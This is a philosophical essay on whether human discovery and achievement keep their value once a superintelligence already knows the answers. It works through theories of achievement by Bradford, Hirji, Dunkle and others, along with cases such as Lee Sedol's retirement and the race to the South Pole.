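# The Value of Human Achievement and Discovery When a Superintelligence Already Knows the Answers

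## The question and the argument for a human entitlement

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including science and art. Most writing about such machines is about whether they would be safe. A smaller literature, much of it in the philosophy of well-being, is about what would be left for people to do if they were. One question is whether proving a theorem, finding a cure or composing a quartet would keep its worth if a machine already had the answer or could produce it in an afternoon. Another is whether anybody would owe people something for the loss, such as a set of problems that the machines leave alone. These questions reached working mathematicians in 2026, when, as Nautilus reports in *From Solving to “Digesting”*, OpenAI released 722 papers of machine-generated results and a mathematician at Anthropic claimed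 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the model Claude, that is about 250,000 pages long and that people have not yet checked.

Early versions of this worry concerned extraterrestrials. In a note to *Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities for Human Affairs*, a Brookings Institution report for NASA, Michael, Baranson and colleagues (1960) wrote that it "has been speculated" that meeting "relatively superior creatures" might hit scientists and engineers hardest, because their professions are most closely tied to the mastery of nature. They gave no data for this. At a Boston symposium in November 1972, the biologist and Nobel laureate George Wald said he could conceive of "no nightmare as terrifying" as communication with a more advanced technology in outer space (transcript in Berendzen, *Life Beyond Earth & the Mind of Man*, 1973). He said he would be proud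 of a human cure for cancer, but that getting one "passively from outer space" would leave humanity attached to the senders "as by an umbilical cord". Later in the discussion he added that he would be happy to know whether such civilizations exist, but feared a continuous transmission that superseded "hard-won creative understanding". In Chiang's *Catching crumbs from the table* (2000), a one-page story in *Nature* written as a journal editorial, the superior minds are "metahumans", who are genetically altered people rather than machines. Twenty-five years after the journal's last submission of original research, ordinary scientists have either quit or taken up "hermeneutics", deciphering metahuman papers and taking metahuman devices apart to see how they work.

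### The four steps

The argument for a human entitlement to inquiry runs as follows.

1. Human discovery and creation are good in themselves, apart from anything they produce.
2. A superintelligence that already has the answers destroys that good or reduces it.
3. Humans have a claim to the good: others owe it to them.
4. So humans have an entitlement to protected inquiry, meaning some arrangement that keeps certain questions or fields open for them to work on without the machine's answers.

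Writers on the subject tend to defend parts of this argument. Lederman (2026), a philosopher at the University of Texas, gives a compact version of the first two steps in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*. Worthwhile discoveries are a scarce resource because each can be made only once, so if machines make them all, nobody can live a life of discovery. He goes on to reject this argument, for a reason given below. *All Play and No Work?* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Ethics*, accepts something like both steps and concludes that people have a prima facie reason to slow AI development down. A prima facie reason carries some weight, but other reasons can outweigh it, and it falls well short of an entitlement.

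Step 3 has the least support. Dietz (2023), in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, comes fairly close to supporting it when he calls it reasonable, from a political point of view, to care about the distribution of opportunities for useful work. Tasioulas (2024), in *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS*, adds that achievement feeds the self-esteem that lets citizens of a democracy "look each other in the eye as equals". Both remarks suggest why a society might address the matter, but neither shows that any particular person could complain that others had failed her.

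Carl Sagan, an astronomer and one of Wald's fellow panellists, objected to step 2. As a student he had learned from textbooks full of other people's discoveries, and it had never upset him that they already knew the answers. If the aliens had beaten a biochemist to a result on vitamin A, "So what?" Wald replied by talking about hydrogen bombs. A better reply would have been that a good student could expect to reach the end of what Sagan's textbooks covered and then discover more, whereas Wald feared that no student could ever reach the end of what the aliens knew. Richard Berendzen, who chaired the meeting, made a point that bears on steps 3 and 4. A person with cancer would not care whether the cure came from a Boston hospital or from Tau Ceti. Patients have claims too, and theirs look more urgent than any that researchers may have.

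The section on what makes an achievement valuable tests step 1. Step 2 takes the longest because many things of value might survive the arrival of a superintelligence. The sections on being first, understanding, Robert Nozick's two imaginary machines, games and purpose each examine one of them, and the section on the mathematics of 2026 compares the theory with events. The section on whether anyone is wronged covers step 3, and the section on what protection would require covers step 4.

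### Goods, losses and wrongs

A thing has instrumental value if it is useful for getting something else, and intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake. Tasioulas offers a quick test for work. If its value were purely instrumental, a universal basic income could fully compensate for its loss. The same test applies to discovery. If the only point of proving theorems were to have the theorems, we would have nothing to regret when a machine supplied them, and step 1 would be false.

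Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Tasioulas sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain make people better off. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that people do well when they get what they want. Objective-list theorists name several goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, that improve a life whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Perfectionism, which often supports a similar list, is the theory that developing and exercising characteristic human capacities is good in itself. Achievement here means roughly what the philosopher Gwen Bradford meant by it, a difficult process that is competently carried out and ends in a product or result. "Competently" means through one's own skill and understanding of what one is doing, so a lucky guess does not qualify.

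Step 1 depends on an objective list theory of well-being or on perfectionism. Dietz points out that a hedonist values achievement only for the pleasure it brings, so for a hedonist the problem would vanish if mathematicians came to enjoy gardening as much as mathematics. Against hedonism, Dietz compares a scientist whose years of effort lead to a cure for a rare disease with the same scientist watching television all day, or working on the cure and failing. The scientist's life seems to go better for her if she finds the cure, even setting aside the benefit to patients. The hedonist can reply that she would probably be happier too, so the comparison alone doesn't settle much.

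Something can also be good without being good for anyone. A person might think the universe is better for containing human mathematics, as it is for containing coral reefs, without thinking that the end of human mathematics would harm any mathematician. That view supports step 1 but not step 3, because a claim needs someone to hold it.

To show that someone has a claim to a good, we have to show that she would be wronged without it, not just worse off. She is wronged when a person or body that owed her something fails to provide it. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and Lederman quotes his despair at arriving "without the reward of priority". Scott's loss was enormous, but Amundsen did not wrong him by skiing faster. If Amundsen had sabotaged the sledges, Scott would have had a complaint. The importance of a good does not create a claim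 to it either. Friendship matters at least as much as discovery, but nobody in particular owes a lonely man friendship.

### One theorem, four versions

Step 2's description of a machine that "already has the answers" covers several different situations. Suppose a mathematician spends six years proving a theorem. In one version, no machine has the proof. She makes no progress for four years, finds a way around the obstacle in the fifth, and writes up the proof in the sixth. Her colleagues learn something that nobody knew before.

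Suppose she does exactly the same work, but a machine had a complete proof before she began and has told no one. This case is called silent knowledge. In a second case, disclosure, the machine's proof is public by her fourth year, and she can either read it or avoid it and carry on. In a third, displacement, machines do all work of this kind. No department hires for it and no supervisor teaches it, so at twenty-two she takes up something else and, unlike in the other cases, never begins the work.

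Under silent knowledge, her proof meets every part of the definition of an achievement. If she loses something because of the machine, it must be something outside the work. Dietz's candidate is "contribution", his word for an achievement that makes the world better than it would otherwise have been. In his example, the gods finally allow Sisyphus's boulder to stay at the top of the hill, where it will go into a temple, but they also send Heracles, who could easily push it up himself. Sisyphus can still push the boulder, but it no longer makes any difference whether he does.

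Whether the mathematician is in his position depends on whether the machine would answer if somebody asked, which the word "silent" leaves open. If it would, her six years of work produced a theorem that somebody could have got by asking. If it never would, humanity can get the theorem only from her, and her contribution is intact. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has experienced something like the first situation. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem on which he had spent considerable time. He found this "not particularly pleasant".

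The same detail matters to Lederman's change of mind. He imagines us learning that an alien discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Nobody would think Fleming's life any worse, he argues, because Fleming relieved a great deal of suffering and the alien did not. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about: the discoverer's joy, the understanding, and the solution to a practical problem. But his alien kept quiet, and nobody could ask it. If it had left a crate of penicillin with instructions in London in 1900, Fleming would have had far less suffering to relieve, and by Lederman's own standard his discovery would have mattered much less. The example is a fair reply to someone who thinks undisclosed knowledge takes away the value of later discoveries, but it does little for a mathematician who faces disclosure.

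A machine can disclose a result more or less fully. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, discuss OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They argue that an answer, even with formal certification, does not solve a mathematical problem. Mathematicians also need a proof they can understand and use. A machine might publish only the word "yes", a certificate that only software can check, or an exposition as clear as a good textbook. With only the "yes", a mathematician knows the theorem is true but still has nearly all her work to do. If the machine publishes the clear exposition, she can do that work herself only by choosing not to read it. Chiang's scientists fall between these cases, because their translations puzzle even the most brilliant of them.

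Displacement can also be partial. In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, Duede (2025) argues from two mathematical cases that computation can extend the creative use of a field's expertise, but that some ways of using AI displace it. A mathematician could keep her job and salary but lose the part of the work that drew her to it.

These situations are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may be useless for another. *All Play and No Work?* predicts both that AI could reduce the incentive to do research, resulting in a "great deskilling", and that even if people carried on, the mere existence of the systems would undermine the meaning and value of their work. Salaries and prizes might strengthen the incentive, but they can't change the fact that the systems exist. Tasioulas thinks that even if deliberate limits on AI preserved people's jobs, those people could feel that their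 work was pointless, because they would know that a machine could do it more efficiently. If he is right, some ways of protecting human inquiry would preserve the activity but lose much of its value.

### Two meanings of self-discovery

"Self-discovery" can mean finding something out for oneself. Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* gives an example. A teacher asked the writer, then in class 10, to make four equilateral triangles from six matchsticks. It seemed impossible, but on the way to school the next day the writer thought of building a pyramid. The writer says that it did not matter who had solved the puzzle before. Presumably the teacher already knew the answer, so the classroom was a small, harmless case of silent knowledge. But the puzzle took a day rather than six years, and a pupil can hope to move on to questions that no teacher has answered.

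Discovery can also mean finding out who one is. Lederman describes a version from Karl Marx's 1844 notebooks, in which people produce things that meet other people's needs, come to recognize the other in themselves, and through that recognition arrive at self-consciousness. Building a matchstick pyramid doesn't do this, because nobody needs the pyramid. Disclosure directly threatens the matchstick kind of discovery, since a person can't work out for herself what someone has just told her. Marx's kind could survive any amount of disclosure as long as other people still needed something from her, but a machine that met every need on request would threaten it even if the machine disclosed nothing.

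## What makes an achievement valuable

The matchstick pyramid was of no use to anyone, and the teacher presumably knew how to build it. If solving the puzzle was still worth something, its value came from working out the solution. Step 1 of the argument needs a theory of this kind of value that covers proofs and quartets as well as classroom puzzles. Gwen Bradford, who published hers while at Rice University, has developed the most complete one, and her rivals mostly define their views against it.

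### Difficulty and competence

In *Achievement*, a short statement of her 2015 book of the same name, Bradford starts with what achievements have in common, a process that ends in a product. The product can be a separate thing, such as a novel, or the activity itself, such as a musical performance. An acorn growing into an oak also fits this description but is not an achievement, so she adds that the process must be difficult and that the person must bring about the product competently.

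Bradford defines difficulty in terms of effort. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for most adults, but it is one for a man with only one arm. *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein, 2016) explains two refinements she makes to this account. First, complexity makes an activity difficult only if it takes effort. A conversation in one's native language is complex but easy. Simple activities can also be difficult, such as holding a heavy rock overhead. Second, only effort above a certain intensity counts. Otherwise, enough years of very mild effort would add up to something more difficult than an hour of agony.

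The competence requirement rules out some kinds of luck. In a later paper, *Failure*, Bradford imagines Charlie, who has never played golf. He swings wildly, facing the wrong way, and a bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. This is not an achievement, however hard he swung, because Charlie doesn't understand what he is doing. Other luck is harmless, and Bradford counts the development of penicillin as an achievement. According to von Kriegstein, she explains in her book that this understanding consists of having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions bring about the product. How many is enough depends on the activity, since building a robot competently takes more knowledge than tying a shoe.

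Perfectionists think it is good to exercise certain human capacities, and they usually count reason among them. Bradford adds the will, which includes our ability to exert effort. On her account, an achievement is valuable because it exercises both, the will through the difficulty of the process and reason through its competence. She thinks that uniting them in a single process with a single result adds value of its own, so an achievement is worth more than the same effort and thought spent on separate things, such as holding rocks overhead and solving easy crosswords.

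Bradford assumes perfectionism more than she argues for it, as von Kriegstein points out, and her idea of the will is open to question. Someone might agree that the will is worth developing but take it to be the disposition to choose rightly, which has little to do with strain. Her best evidence is that people bake bread and brew beer in their spare time when they could buy better. Since they may do this for fun, she tries to exclude that explanation by imagining a utopia where machines supply everything anyone needs at the press of a button and a pill cures boredom. According to Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, Bradford expects that people there would still look for challenges. This is a prediction about hypothetical people, so it is weaker evidence than what people already do.

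### Why the product is not enough

An obvious alternative is that an achievement is worth whatever its product is worth. Bradford calls this the Simple Product View. Being on top of Mount Everest has little value in itself, and a helicopter passenger gets there just as surely as a climber does, so on this view the climber has wasted her effort. (The pilot is another matter. Bradford credits Didier Delsalle, the only person to have flown a helicopter to the top when she wrote, with a remarkable achievement.)

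Bradford's main case against the Simple Product View, retold in Hirji's *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018), compares two novelists. Smith writes a novel with the usual mixture of frustration and good days. Jones writes an equally good one, but while writing it he loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health and finds the work agonizing. Bradford judges that Jones has achieved more. The novels are equally valuable, so the difference must come from the difficulty. She allows that a valuable product can make an achievement better overall, but she doesn't count this as part of what she calls the essential value, which every achievement has just by being difficult and competent.

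Her theory is therefore egalitarian. On Hirji's reading, a third grader who solves a simple equation may achieve no less than a brilliant mathematician who finds a new proof, provided they try equally hard. This supports step 1 less than it first appears to, because discovery is then good in itself but no better than anything else that takes the same effort and skill. A mathematician who lost her field to machines could recover everything essential by taking up cabinet-making, if she found it hard enough. On this theory, people may need something difficult to do, but they do not need inquiry in particular, so the theory gives little support to an entitlement to protected inquiry.

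### Failures that are achievements

If the essential value of an achievement lies in the process, that value cannot depend on reaching the goal, and Bradford accepts this. In her semi-fictional version of the story, Alexander Graham Bell set out to make a hearing aid for his wife and mother and ended up with the telephone, so he achieved a great deal despite failing at what he was trying to do. She also counts a difficult, competent process that proves fruitless as an achievement, with the value that achievements have.

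In *Failure* she adds that attaining an end has value beyond the value of trying, because capacities are for something and practical reason is for attaining ends. She also proposes that many ends have the form "this rather than that", which would explain why failing can be bad and not just the absence of something good. For example, a runner aims to place in the race rather than finish lower. The runner fails if she finishes lower, but if a tornado stops the race after a few minutes, she has neither succeeded nor failed.

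A mathematician may spend six years proving a theorem without knowing that a machine already has a proof. If she aims to prove the theorem, the machine makes no difference to her success. But if she aims to settle a question that nobody and nothing has settled, she has failed without ever finding out. How bad that is depends on how much success counts compared with trying. Bradford is inclined to give most of the weight to trying, but she describes other options, including one on which effort is worth nothing unless it succeeds. On that option, a hidden machine could make the mathematician's six years of work worthless. Few people would accept this about a theorem, I suspect because few mathematicians aim only at being first.

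### Talent, competitors and worthy goals

Hirji's objection to Bradford adapts a story from Virginia Woolf's *A Room of One's Own*. William and Judith are siblings and equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William goes to grammar school and then to London, where he writes classics. Judith does the housework, has to marry against her will, and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. On Bradford's theory, if Judith struggles more than William, her achievement has more essential value than his, and even more than the better poems she would have written with his advantages.

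Hirji finds this hard to accept from a perfectionist, who is supposed to care whether people develop their abilities. Most of Judith's difficulty is in finding a free hour and convincing herself that she may spend it writing, which exercises her will but doesn't develop her talent for poetry. The same is true of Jones, because losing a dog is not part of writing a novel. Bradford replied to Hirji in conversation that our intuitions are a poor guide to which part of an achievement's value is essential. That may be true, but Bradford relies on the same kind of intuition in her own case of the two novelists.

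Hirji also describes a violinist who, after months of practice, plays a very difficult piece with ease. On Bradford's account, the performance is not an achievement for the violinist, though his training may have been. Hirji thinks the ease shows how far he has perfected his skill. She therefore keeps Bradford's requirements of process, product and competence but replaces difficulty with the requirement that the activity test the limit of one of the person's perfectionist capacities. A person can reach the limit of some capacities only by producing a good product. If a colleague contaminates a scientist's samples and she misses the cure as a result, she has not fully expressed her ability as a scientist, however hard she worked.

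Dunkle still requires an achievement to be difficult, but he measures difficulty by the average competitor's effort instead of the achiever's own. An achievement is difficult if the average competitor would need more effort for it than for an average task of the same kind. A writer who injects capsaicin, the burning compound in chillies, under his skin makes an essay harder to write, but the finished essay is no greater an achievement. A painter who produces her most original work with unusual ease has achieved a great deal, because other painters would have had to struggle for it. Dunkle also drops the competence condition. In his view, a treasure hunter who follows a dowsing rod and stumbles on a well-hidden treasure has achieved something valuable. By the same reasoning, Charlie's hole-in-one might count too, which is a serious drawback of his account.

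Von Kriegstein objects that effort alone doesn't account for talent. A third grader who swims a mile may try as hard as Michael Phelps did when he won Olympic gold, yet Phelps has surely achieved more as a swimmer. According to Hirji and Dunkle, von Kriegstein's later work keeps effort and adds a second kind of difficulty, the likelihood that an adult of average abilities would fail. The greatest achievements are difficult in both ways. In a separate paper, *Effort and Achievement* (2017), von Kriegstein looks for the most plausible version of the idea that effort determines the size or value of an achievement. Hirji reports that he distinguishes the absolute amount of effort a person gives from the share of their available effort, and thinks both count.

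Bradford is willing to call an art heist an achievement, but other philosophers give the worth of the goal a larger role. Von Kriegstein contrasts her with James Griffin, who treats "achievement" as a term of praise, so that nothing plainly bad can qualify. Dietz's "contribution" also belongs with these views, since it depends on the difference an achievement makes to the world.

### The mathematician under each theory

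The table applies these theories to the mathematician. The last row measures the worth of her product by the difference it makes.

| Theory | Lost under silent knowledge | Lost under disclosure | Lost under displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradford: effort and competence | Nothing essential | Nothing essential if she works unaided; much of the effort if she reads the proof | The effort and skill, unless she finds something else as demanding |
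| Hirji: the limit of a capacity | Nothing | Nothing if she works unaided; the test of her ability if she reads the proof | The full development of her ability |
| Dunkle: competitors' effort | Nothing, if the machine is not a competitor | Most of it, unless her colleagues also refuse to read the proof | The achievement, since she never begins |
| Von Kriegstein: effort and likelihood of failure | Nothing | Nothing if she works unaided; both kinds of difficulty if she copies | Both kinds of difficulty, though other pursuits may offer them |
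| Contribution | Most of it if the machine would answer; nothing if it never would | Nearly all, apart from anything new in her own proof | Little more, because the machine already supplies the results |

Theories of effort imply roughly no loss under silent knowledge, while theories of the product imply a large one once the mathematician's product adds nothing. She struggles just as hard and understands just as much whether or not a machine has the proof. But Bradford's theory allows for some loss in the extra value that a product brings. Bradford suggests that Bell produced a world with telephones in it, which is better than a world without them. If anyone could have had the theorem by asking, the mathematician's proof improves the world very little, and her achievement is worth less overall even though its essential value is intact.

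Dunkle's theory also raises the question of whether the machine counts as a competitor. Suppose an average theorem takes the average mathematician one unit of effort and this one takes six. If one competitor in a hundred is a machine that makes no effort, the averages fall to 0.99 and 5.94, which hardly matters. If ninety in a hundred are machines, they fall to 0.1 and 0.6, and her theorem barely stands out. However, Dunkle writes of comparisons between "actual persons (living or historical)", and for the sake of argument he measures effort by how it feels. A machine that feels no strain has no score on that measure, rather than a score of zero, so it should stay out of the average.

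It is less clear that achievements lose value on the product side. The Simple Product View counts the value of the product, and a theorem is just as deep and useful if a machine also has a copy. The loss is large only if we instead count the difference a person's work makes, and that measure can be too harsh. A lifeguard who rescues a child has done something worthwhile even if a second lifeguard was a yard behind him, though he is perhaps a little less of a hero if he knew the other was the stronger swimmer. The size of the loss also depends on what the product was for. It is greatest for a cure, whose main purpose is to help patients, and smaller for a theorem with no application, so this argument gives less support to people who worry mainly about pure mathematics.

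Under disclosure, the theories differ on whether she can keep her achievement by refusing to read the machine's proof. On Bradford's and Hirji's theories she can, because she does the same work as before. On Dunkle's, her refusal looks like the capsaicin case, because she has made the task harder for herself when the average competitor would simply read the proof. But he adds that needless difficulty does count when enough people share it, as with the rules of baseball. So she gains nothing by abstaining alone, but proofs could become achievements again if a whole community of mathematicians agreed not to look. They would then be doing something close to playing a game, which Thomas Hurka defends as valuable for its difficulty.

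If only contribution matters, a displaced mathematician loses little more by giving up work that had already stopped contributing. On Hirji's theory, the serious loss begins when she gives it up. She is then in Judith's position, because nobody teaches her or gives her time and problems to work on, and so she never finds out what she could have done. Hirji thinks Judith's situation is tragic even if she is pleased with her sonnets and never dreamed of writing anything better. The same would apply to a displaced mathematician who was content.

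Hirji's theory supports step 1 better than the others here because it explains why cabinet-making might not compensate a person with a gift for mathematics. The strength of that support depends on how narrowly she defines the capacities. Her provisional list is broad, covering practical and theoretical reason, creativity, physical abilities and probably the will. If the relevant capacity is theoretical reason, the mathematician might reach its limit in chess, but chess will not be a substitute if the capacity is as specific as Judith's gift for poetry. Hirji leaves the final list to other work, and the case for protecting inquiry in particular needs the more specific reading.

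### Help by degrees

In practice, a machine can help a person with only part of a task, whereas in the examples so far it either had the whole proof or was not involved. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, Danaher and Nyholm examine how such help affects achievement in paid work. They begin with Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion of the board game Go, who lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, saying that he could no longer be at the top even if he became number one.

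Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by four criteria: the value of what the person produced, whether she played a significant part in producing it beyond mere luck, how much effort and sacrifice her commitment took, and whether she acted voluntarily. None of these is decisive alone. They count Lee's victories as achievements although they think that winning at Go is neither good nor bad in itself, and they allow that Mozart's operas might be great achievements even if he wrote them with little effort. An "achievement gap" arises when automation takes away the chance to meet these criteria.

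If a machine takes over a whole job, the worker no longer helps produce anything. When people stay on to work with machines, the damage depends on their role. Those who maintain the machines resemble a touring musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but less valuable than the performance. Those who follow a machine's orders, like warehouse workers whose routes an algorithm plans, lose independence and creativity. Supervisors do best, but even they may not produce the result themselves. AlphaGo's designers, for example, did not work out its winning moves, which surprised them as much as anyone. Machines also reduce the effort workers have to commit, which is usually why people buy them. Danaher and Nyholm think automation threatens voluntariness least, partly because most people already work out of necessity.

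Their argument needs a qualification, because saving effort is not always a loss. Suppose the mathematician asks a machine for help in her fourth year. If it tells her only that her current approach cannot work, she saves months of effort and still understands every step of the eventual proof. If it gives her a lemma, a smaller result on which the main proof relies, she still fully understands the proof as long as she can follow the lemma. If she can only cite the lemma, her competence falls as well as her effort, because she no longer knows why her theorem is true. In the extreme case, the machine plans the whole proof and she fills in routine details, which makes her an order-follower.

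On Bradford's theory, effort and competence both come in degrees, so her achievement shrinks along this scale and at some point drops below the threshold. Dunkle's theory has more trouble with this scale because it has no competence condition. If she has the machine and her competitors do not, they would need six years to get what she gets in an afternoon, and the theory struggles to explain why her afternoon's work is not a magnificent achievement. Dunkle could reply that asking a machine and proving a theorem are different activities, with different competitors. But that reply depends on how the result came about, which is the kind of thing the competence condition was meant to assess.

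Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that Danaher and Nyholm's claim is ambiguous. The weak thesis is that automation will open some achievement gaps. The strong thesis is that it will leave fewer opportunities for achievement at work overall. The strong thesis needs the further premise that automation destroys more such opportunities than it creates, and Scripter thinks they have not established it. (Brett Karlan's narrower worry, that AI will take achievements from people who are already disadvantaged, does not depend on the total.)

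Scripter's main example is a doctor who uses AI to diagnose patients. Specialists lose some of the achievement of diagnosing a rare cancer, but doctors in remote places can now save patients they would otherwise have lost. He calls this "achievement spread". People can also put the time they save into other demanding work, which he calls an "achievement swap". An economist told him that statistical software now did the laborious calculations of thirty or forty years ago, and that he and his colleagues spent far more time on the conceptual work of building models, which was still difficult but more enjoyable.

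The economist's case is more convincing. In the doctor's case, patients clearly gain, but it is less clear that the doctor has achieved more. If the machine made the diagnosis, then by Danaher and Nyholm's conditions the result is more valuable, but the doctor contributed less to it, perhaps with less effort or sacrifice. Scripter answers that diagnosis is only a step towards healing and that the rest of a doctor's work is still hard.

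He also imagines a company selling a technology that lets ordinary people cure any illness with a touch, and he concedes that these "Techno-Healers" would achieve little or nothing by curing people. He doubts that medicine will resemble this in the near or middle term. He says achievement spread is typical where the machine does a subordinate task, difficult tasks remain around it, and one person's success does not come at another's expense.

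Unlike a diagnostic app, a superintelligence would remove the second of those conditions. It could also do the remaining difficult tasks, so a worker would have no other task to switch to that still needed her effort. She could choose to do some of the work without its help. That might harm nobody in mathematics, but a patient would have good reason to object if a doctor preferred to work out the diagnosis unaided.

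## Whether it matters to be first, in science and in art

On most theories of achievement, being first has no separate value. Yet scientists care a great deal about priority, and some have fought bitterly over it. If being first is valuable in itself, a superintelligence could deprive people of it without changing anything else about their work.

### The scarcity argument

Lederman grew up on stories of polar explorers, and his argument that each discovery can be made only once comes from them. A remark attributed to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange applies the point to physics. Newton was the most fortunate of geniuses, it runs, because there is only one system of the world to establish. (The quotation page *Joseph Louis Lagrange* traces the remark only to an astronomy textbook of 1906, more than ninety years after Lagrange died, so the wording may not be his.)

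The argument has more force against machines than against human rivals. When Amundsen beat Scott to the South Pole, one explorer lost the honour and another gained it. If a machine makes the discovery, nobody may gain anything, because a machine may not be capable of achievement. The loss is also hard to reverse. A university can reopen a department and people can relearn a craft, but they can't go back to not knowing a theorem.

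People who were never first at anything could lose something too. Lederman describes his own work as a backwater and himself as no star. He still understands enough of what the stars do to feel part of a joint human effort, and he expects to lose that feeling if machines take over and their work becomes incomprehensible to him. Scott found in 1912 that he had lost the race to the South Pole, but anyone who read the news could still think of the Pole as somewhere people had reached.

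Being first has little or no value alone. Anyone who multiplies two random forty-digit numbers will almost certainly get an answer that nobody has written down before, but a life spent doing this would be close to worthless. At most, priority adds to the value of a discovery that was worth making anyway. The scarcity argument therefore has to be about discoveries that are worth making and within human reach. Those may well be limited, even though there are infinitely many mathematical truths and no machine could find them all.

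Lederman's story of William Shanks supports the same conclusion. In 1873 Shanks published π to 707 digits, calculated by hand, but a mistake at the 527th digit made the rest wrong. He then spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers, which a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Shanks had still done it first, but his work came to look like a waste of time, and Lederman finds his story sad.

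### Aliens at the South Pole

Lederman gives up the scarcity argument because of an example in which an alien discovered penicillin before Fleming. The example leaves out disclosure. It is also a weak test because Fleming's discovery saved thousands of lives, perhaps millions. If being first added a little value to that, we would hardly notice its absence in the example.

A discovery with no practical use is a fairer test. Suppose the alien had proved a theorem with no applications, and a human later proved it without knowing of the alien's proof. She still has the joy and understanding that Lederman cares about, so on his view she has lost nothing. That seems right to me, but someone who cares about priority could disagree, and the penicillin case gives him no reason to change his mind.

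The South Pole is an even better example, because standing on it was of little practical use to anyone. Amundsen was the first human to get there. Suppose geologists later found that aliens had landed there ten thousand years earlier. Strictly speaking, Amundsen would then have come second, but it would be odd to say that his expedition had turned out like Scott's, which lost a race to him, because the aliens were not in that race. People seem to value being first among those who are trying to do the same thing and who report to the same public.

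A machine whose results stay unpublished resembles the aliens, but one that publishes solutions to problems mathematicians are working on is much more like Amundsen, even if it isn't trying to win. Mathematicians could try to restore the race by agreeing to ignore machine results, as marathon officials ignore a passing cyclist. But a runner can't finish sooner by looking at the cyclist, whereas a mathematician can use the machine's proof, so she would have to convince her colleagues that she hadn't read it.

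Lederman's conclusion does not console him. He says he was trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it, and to believe that the prize goes to whoever is first. He suspects that a later culture will rightly drop this value, and he expects to mourn it anyway. He compares this to the loss of the dialects of Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's family lives. Young people there no longer speak the dialects, which have separate words for boiled, dried and seasoned chestnuts. The old people can grieve for the dialects without wanting to return to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. This seems a sensible way to feel about being first, and it means scientists' grief is poor evidence that the world would be worse overall.

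### New to a person and new in history

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished two kinds of creativity. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it. It is also historically creative if nobody else in human history has had it before. A pupil who works out Pythagoras's theorem for herself is creative only in the psychological sense. People can still be psychologically creative when a machine has already found the answer but has not shared it. Whether they can be historically creative depends on whether the machine's unpublished results belong to human history. An alien's results would not, but the answer is less clear for a machine that people built and trained.

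In *Joy in Discovery*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that a discovery should bring joy if it is new to the person making it. He begins with a physicist (Fritz Houtermans or Hans Bethe, depending on the account) whose girlfriend remarked on the beauty of the stars. The physicist replied that he was the only man in the world who knew why they shone. Yudkowsky does not object to the man's euphoria, but he asks why a discovery should be worth less because someone else has already made it.

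The kindest explanation he can think of is that people don't struggle for years with a problem when they could look up the answer in a library. The struggle deepens their understanding, and the answer then makes sense of everything at once. A less kind explanation is that people value things more when they take effort, as students are said to value a fraternity more after a harsh initiation. The least kind is that they enjoy beating everyone else. If that were the only reason, he says, Newton used up much of the fun physics would ever offer.

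Yudkowsky argues against caring whether you are the only one who knows something. He takes modern physics to imply that the universe is infinite, so somebody somewhere already knows the answer to every answerable question. If other people's knowledge spoiled the joy of discovery, everyone who ever felt it would have been mistaken. He regards that as absurd and concludes that whether something is a mystery depends on the person. If you don't know how your brain closes your fist, it is a mystery to you, regardless of what neuroscientists know.

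In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that a neighbour can tell you the answer but a duplicate of Newton in a distant galaxy can't. This is the same difference as in the penicillin case. Another reader said that players of computer adventure games used to be stuck on a puzzle for weeks and then feel a small thrill when they solved it. Now the solutions are online, and this reader looks them up out of frustration, though nobody makes him, and loses the thrill. If a superintelligence answered questions on request, every problem would be like those puzzles, and people could have the joy of discovery only if they resisted asking.

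When a problem was unsolved, people couldn't give in to the temptation to look up the answer. Yudkowsky notes that working on something your civilization doesn't know is a sure way to avoid spoilers, and that the hope of a prize may be what keeps a person on one problem long enough to understand it deeply. So even if being first has no value in itself, the chance of being first has given people a reason to do the slow work that brings more personal goods, such as understanding.

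He also makes an exception for the joy of helping your civilization by telling it something new, which is available only once per discovery. He compares its supply to that of Nobel Prizes. This is close to what Dietz calls contribution. The exception suggests that the scarcity argument is sound for the chance to tell people something they need or want to know, but much weaker for novelty as such.

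### Lee Sedol and being the best

Lee Sedol's complaint when he retired from Go was about rank and not about discovery. There was now, he said, "an entity that cannot be defeated". But being the best resembles being first, since one person can have it only if others do not. Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, examines three things the complaint might mean and accepts only one of them as a serious worry. (He notes that Lee may also have had political reasons for leaving Korean Go, so his interest is in the complaint and not in Lee's actual motives.)

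The most natural reading is that being the greatest of all time has a special value, and that no human can now have it in Go. Karlan thinks this value is small. If only five people in the universe played Go, all of them badly, being the greatest player would be worth almost nothing. If two brilliant players fought a series of exhausting games, and the same one always won by the narrowest margin, nearly all the value would be in the games and very little in that player's winning every time.

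Karlan also doubts that AlphaGo belongs in the ranking. Learning Go was not difficult for the program in any obvious sense, and the program probably lacks the beliefs and reasons that competent causation requires. A fighter jet could cover 400 metres faster than Usain Bolt, but this does not diminish the achievement of being the fastest human sprinter. One might object that thinking is different, because people have always known that horses outrun them but until recently had no rival at reasoning. Karlan replies that, according to perfectionism, we should develop capacities that are characteristic of humans, and these need not be unique to humans. If we met aliens who could reason as we do, our own reasoning would be no less worth developing.

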